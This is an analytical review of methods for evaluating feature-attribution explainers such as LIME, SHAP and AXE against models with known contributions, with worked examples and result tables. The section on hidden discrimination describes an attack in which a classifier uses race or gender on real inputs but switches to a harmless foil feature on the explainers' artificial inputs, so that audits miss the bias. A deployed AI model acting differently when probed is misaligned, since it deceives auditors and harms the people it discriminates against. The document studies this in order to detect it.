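In the logistic regression results, stable explainers differ from unstable ones mainly in that they don't use random sampling. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input are the three most stable explainers on all eight datasets, and none of them samples randomly. The stability scores of SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP, which rely on random sampling, are often close to those of random explanations.

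The size of the disturbance probably explains this. The experimenters used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 for the stability tests. If SmoothGrad draws new random samples for the disturbed input, its scores change slightly even when the input has barely moved, and dividing that change by such a tiny movement gives an enormous result. The experimenters fixed the random seed, which should prevent this if the software restarts from the same seed for each explanation, but the scores suggest that it didn't. In that case, the measure mostly records how much an explainer varies between runs.

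Stability and accuracy are somewhat related in the table. Their rank correlation is about 0.74 across the seven rows and about 0.58 without the random baseline. But there are very few explainers, and two of the three perfect ones happen to involve no sampling, so this is not enough evidence to treat a good stability score as a sign of accuracy.

The prediction gaps are therefore the only robustness scores in these experiments that clearly agreed with a known ground truth, which was the weights of a logistic regression. Deletion and preservation did no better than chance against MIAS in the 2021 data. A fairer test would measure both the removal effects and the true contributions in log odds, use the same reference point for both, and correlate the scores across individual instances. A removal measure should do well on that test when it removes one feature at a time from an additive model,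 because the algebra guarantees it. It is still unknown how much of that agreement remains when the measure removes several features at once.

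## Whether results on known models carry over to black boxes

Tests on interpretable models matter only if we can learn something from them about explanations of black boxes. The usual argument is that an explainer that fails on a simple model is unlikely to succeed on a complicated one, though passing proves little. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) accept this limit in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, writing that their test can identify poor explainers but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

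LIME and SHAP are supposed to work on any model, so a single failure on a known model refutes that claim. But a bank wants to know whether SHAP works on its own neural network, and a failure on a simple model is evidence about that only under two assumptions. First, the test has to use the definition of a contribution that the explainer is designed to estimate, or a correct explanation can fail. Second, the explainer's errors must not come from something peculiar to the simple model, since such errors may not occur on the neural network.

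The poor results of LIME and SHAP on logistic regression are open to doubt for two reasons. MIAS measures contributions from zero, while SHAP measures them from a reference point, and the worst scores came from datasets with categorical features.

### Additive models with curves and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer used more complicated models whose contributions they still knew. Each model is a sum of terms, but a term can be any function of one or more features, as in a + eᵇ + log(ab). They generated 2,000 such formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. They also used real data to train generalized additive models (GAMs), which fit smooth curves to the features, and neural networks that add up the outputs of separate small networks.

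LIME and SHAP give one score per feature, so there is nothing to compare directly with a term that combines two features. An algorithm called MatchEffects gets around this:

1. Link a term of the model to a score in the explanation if they share a feature.
2. Put all the terms and scores that are connected by links into one group.
3. Compare the total of the model's terms in each group with the total of the explanation's scores.

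For example, suppose the model is a + 2ab + c and the instance is a = 1, b = 2, c = 5. The terms are 1, 4 and 5. The first two share feature a, so the test checks whether the explanation's scores for a and b add up to 1 + 4 = 5. Scores of 1 and 4 pass, but so do scores of −10 and 15. The test doesn't measure how well an explainer divides an interaction between its features, which is often the hardest part of explaining a black box.

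If the model's terms link all the features together, only the grand total can be checked. Carmichael and Scheirer recognize this and report how closely the model's terms match single features, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For LIME and SHAP, the match was 0.979 on the Boston housing data and 0.971 on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. A model of the 13 Boston features would get the same score as the Boston models if it had a single interaction, between two features that also have their own terms. The models tested therefore had hardly any interactions, though they were more curved than a logistic regression.

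### Converting the scores to one definition

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, the 2023 version of the study, criticizes earlier tests for treating a linear model's coefficients as the truth for LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer instead convert each explainer's scores before comparing them. They divide each LIME coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply it by the feature's value, because LIME's coefficients apply to standardized features. They add the average of the true contributions back to SHAP's scores, because SHAP measures contributions relative to an average.

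They measured the error by cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so 0 is perfect. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested MAPLE, SHAPR (a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features) and PDP, which averages the model's output over the data while holding one feature fixed. These were the average errors on real data:

| Dataset and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
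| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | |
| Home equity loans, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | |
| Home equity loans, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

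SHAP is almost perfect, even on COMPAS and the loan data, which have categorical features. Its average rank correlation with MIAS on logistic regression was only 0.212. The datasets, models and metrics differ, but the conversion probably accounts for much of the contrast. If so, we can infer little from SHAP's earlier failure about how it would do on a black box.

The conversion favors SHAP, though, because it takes the average contributions from the ground truth. In an additive neural network, adding 10 to one small network's output and subtracting 10 from another's doesn't change any prediction. An explainer that uses only the full model's predictions therefore can't recover those constants, but the conversion supplies them to SHAP. If they are large, even an explanation of all zeros would score well after the conversion.

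LIME's scores get no such correction, and converting them to contributions by multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives the wrong answer for curved terms. Suppose a model contains the term a², and a is spread evenly between −1 and 1. At a = 0.5 the term contributes 0.25, but its slope is 1, so the conversion gives 0.5 even if LIME finds the exact slope. SHAP's exact score is 0.25 minus the term's average of 1/3, so adding back the 1/3 gives the right answer. Some of LIME's error therefore comes from defining a contribution as slope times value, and the experiment is better evidence about SHAP than about LIME.

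### Where the explainers begin to fail

On the 2,000 formulas, every explainer's errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction, which went up to three. SHAP remained the most accurate. Typical neural networks have more interactions than these formulas, and their interactions involve more features. The 2023 version concludes that an explainer that does badly on these formulas shouldn't be expected to do well on a black box. This trend supports the sanity-check argument better than one bad score on one simple model would.

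The trend is less clear for LIME, because it explained only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP. Both typically failed on formulas that accept only a narrow range of inputs, because some of their altered inputs fell outside that range. LIME seemed to improve as features were added only because the larger formulas it could explain were simpler.

The results on real data are evidence against the second assumption, that errors don't depend on peculiarities of the test model. On the loan data, LIME's error was 0.949 for the GAM and 0.193 for the neural network, although both models had the same features and interactions. A tester who tried only the GAM would have wrongly expected LIME to do just as badly on the network. Being easy for a person to read evidently doesn't make a model easy for LIME to explain.

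Additive models also suit SHAP unusually well. SHAP runs the model on off-distribution inputs, which do little harm when each term depends on one feature, but a network that combines all its features may respond erratically to them. SHAP's largest error, 0.049, was on the digits dataset, where every term combined two pixels, although that dataset also had the most features.

Average errors can hide serious failures. One feature of the Boston data is calculated from the proportion of Black residents in each town. Carmichael and Scheirer found that MAPLE entirely missed this feature's effect on the neural network's predicted prices. Someone using MAPLE to look for racial bias in this model would have missed it. LIME found only the average effect. The normalized errors were 3.59 for MAPLE, 3.04 for LIME, and 0.129 for SHAP.

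### Neural networks that rank search results

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues applied the same idea to search. Their model scores each document by adding up the outputs of 100 small neural networks, one per feature, and they took those outputs as the features' true contributions. They trained it on a Yahoo dataset, picked 20 queries at random, and for each query explained the documents the model ranked second and tenth.

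They compared LIME, SHAP and two explainers designed for ranking with four new versions of LIME, which differ in how they generate artificial documents. One measure, Overlap AUC, adds up the share of top features that an explanation gets right as the number of top features grows. The other, rank-biased overlap (RBO), compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. With 5,000 samples, some of the results were:

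| Explainer | Overlap AUC, second | RBO, second | Overlap AUC, tenth | RBO, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New LIME, Latin hypercube sampling | 2.46 | 0.21 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| New LIME, Gaussian sampling | 2.44 | 0.20 | 2.31 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 1.96 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 1.94 | 0.19 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 1.93 | 0.19 | 1.93 | 0.20 |

Random scores for 100 features should get an Overlap AUC of about 50 under the published formula, so the reported values must be on a different scale and are only useful for comparing explainers. LIME and SHAP did about as well as random scores. The new versions did somewhat better on Overlap AUC but hardly any better on RBO.

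SHAP was nearly perfect on Carmichael and Scheirer's additive networks, so its poor results on Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' networks, which have the same structure, don't show that it fails on neural networks in general. The most likely reason for the difference is that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues compared SHAP's scores with the raw outputs of the small networks, including their arbitrary constants. They also compared LIME's slopes with those outputs without multiplying the slopes by the features' values.

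Two details fit this interpretation. First, SHAP's results are identical at all five sample sizes, from 500 to 5,000. We would expect this if SHAP had already found each feature's exact distance from its average contribution, since its regression can fit an additive model perfectly once it has enough samples. Second, nine of the ten features that most often top the true lists are the same for both groups of documents. This would happen if constants dominated those lists, but it could also happen if the same features matter for every document.

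Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also report that most explanations were more accurate for documents ranked tenth than for those ranked second, and attribute this difference to an imbalance in the artificial samples. Their results don't clearly show the difference. With 5,000 samples, three of the four new versions had a higher Overlap AUC for the documents ranked second.

### AXE and its three principles

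All these tests need a model with known contributions. AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation), which Kaivalya Rawal and colleagues propose in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, needs neither known contributions nor altered inputs. They base it on three principles:

- **Local contextualization:** a measure shouldn't always favor the same explanation for different instances.
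- **Model relativism:** it shouldn't always favor the same explanation for different models.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** it shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on off-distribution inputs.

Their objections to ground truth apply mainly to using a linear model's weights. The weights are the same for every instance, which violates the first principle. They also argue that the second principle fails, because rank-based metrics give an explanation the same score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. This is a fair criticism of rank-based metrics, but cosine similarity would distinguish the two models. MIAS meets all three principles, but nobody can read it from a black box.

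Rawal and colleagues object to removal measures, arguing that any measure of how well an explanation predicts the model's response to artificial changes inherently favors a particular explainer. With Gaussian noise and squared error, that explainer is essentially LIME, and with other choices it is the gradient or SHAP. Choosing the measure then just amounts to preferring one explainer. But the same objection applies to AXE, because an explainer could search for the features that give the best AXE score. Every computable measure has an explainer that maximizes it, so what matters is whether the thing it measures is worth maximizing.

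AXE measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output. For each instance, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar instances in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the instance from its outputs for those k neighbors.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

The AXE score is the share of correct predictions. (As printed, the algorithm leaves the instance in the dataset, where it would be its own nearest neighbor. With k = 1, almost any explanation would then be perfect, so the code presumably excludes it.)

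Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with four clusters of points, centered at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that uses only the sign of the first feature. For a point at (2, 2), the nearest points by the first feature all get the same prediction, so an explanation that ranks this feature first scores about 1. The nearest points by the second feature are split between the classes, so an explanation that wrongly ranks the second feature first scores about 0.5. Adding noise to the first feature, as the prediction gap does, doesn't change the prediction until the noise is large enough to move the point across the boundary at 0, and by then many of the altered points are off-distribution.

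### Catching explanations that hide discrimination

The main experiment uses an attack by Slack and colleagues. In this attack, a model bases its decisions about real people on race or gender, but switches to a harmless "foil" feature when it gets the kind of artificial input that LIME or SHAP generates. The explainer then reports the foil as important, which hides the discrimination.

Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from three datasets about credit and crime. They wrote explanations by hand that ranked the protected feature, a foil or some other feature first, and tested whether each measure scored explanations with the protected feature first above those with a foil first. AXE passed this test for all ten models. The prediction gap on important features failed it for three, and the gap on unimportant features failed it for seven.

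The comparison favors AXE even more if we also require the protected feature to beat the other features. AXE still passes for all ten models, while the gap on important features passes for only four. This is strong evidence that the trick used on the explainers can also work on removal measures. The test is also close to ideal for AXE, because a single feature determines the model's decisions about real people, so neighbors that share that feature almost always get the same decision.

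The paper also compares AXE with eight other measures on four datasets from OpenXAI. The evidence for AXE there is mostly that it gave similar results for different values of k and that random explanations scored surprisingly well on the prediction gaps. The second result doesn't seem to hold in general, because random explanations of a logistic regression did worst on both gaps on OpenXAI's synthetic data.

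### Predicting the output or describing the model

A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose a bank's model uses income, debt and missed payments. The data also includes an outside credit score based on the same three features, but the model ignores that score. Applicants with similar credit scores will nearly always get the same decision, while applicants with similar incomes often won't. With n = 1, AXE would therefore rate an explanation that names the credit score above one that names any feature the model uses.

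AXE can also make the opposite mistake and underrate a feature that the model depends on. In XOR, where the class depends on the product of two features, neither feature predicts anything on its own, so AXE with n = 1 would score each no higher than an irrelevant feature. AXE is also of little use for telling good explanations from bad ones when nearly everyone gets the same prediction, since the neighbors will usually agree whichever features the explanation includes.

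Rawal and colleagues don't discuss correlated features. They justify AXE with user studies which suggest that useful explanations help people predict what a model will do. That is a reasonable purpose, and the credit score may be a good answer for it. But their main experiment has a different purpose. An explanation that reveals race is correct there because the model *uses* race, and an auditor would not be satisfied with a feature that merely predicts the decisions.

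The January 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, sharpens this tension. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways, and explanations could help someone choose between them. The paper restates model relativism to require that explanations reveal differences in the models' internal mechanisms. It uses the 2025 table of attacks as evidence and reports no new experiment.

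AXE can't meet this stronger requirement when two models make identical predictions on the data, because it uses only those predictions. Suppose features a and d are always equal, and one model uses a while the other uses d. AXE gives every explanation the same score for both models. Telling the models apart by their outputs requires an input where a and d differ, which is off-distribution. AXE avoids such queries because an attacker can exploit them, but sometimes only they can reveal which feature a model uses.

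### What a tester of a deployed model can claim

Suppose the bank explains its neural network's decisions with SHAP. If SHAP does well on a logistic regression, the bank can claim only that SHAP has no basic fault. It would learn more by training an additive neural network on its own applications and comparing SHAP's scores with that network's own, both measured from the same reference point. This would show how well SHAP works on the bank's data and on curves like those in its model, but not on interactions between features. Tests that intervene on synthetic data can include interactions, but they would evaluate SHAP on a different network from the bank's.

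To make claims about the deployed model itself, the bank has to query it or use its past decisions. A removal measure supports a claim such as "replacing this applicant's income with the average would change the log odds by 2", if the altered application is realistic. A stability measure supports the claim that similar applicants get similar explanations. A high AXE score supports the claim that the named features are enough to predict most of the model's decisions about real applicants.

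Removal and AXE have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it is worth using both and investigating where they disagree. If the outside credit score does well on AXE but replacing it changes nothing, the model may be ignoring the score or behaving differently on artificial inputs. The bank can look for real applicants with nearly the same income, debt and missed payments but different credit scores. If the model treats them alike, it is probably ignoring the credit score. If there are no such applicants, past decisions can't show which is true, and someone will have to look inside the model.
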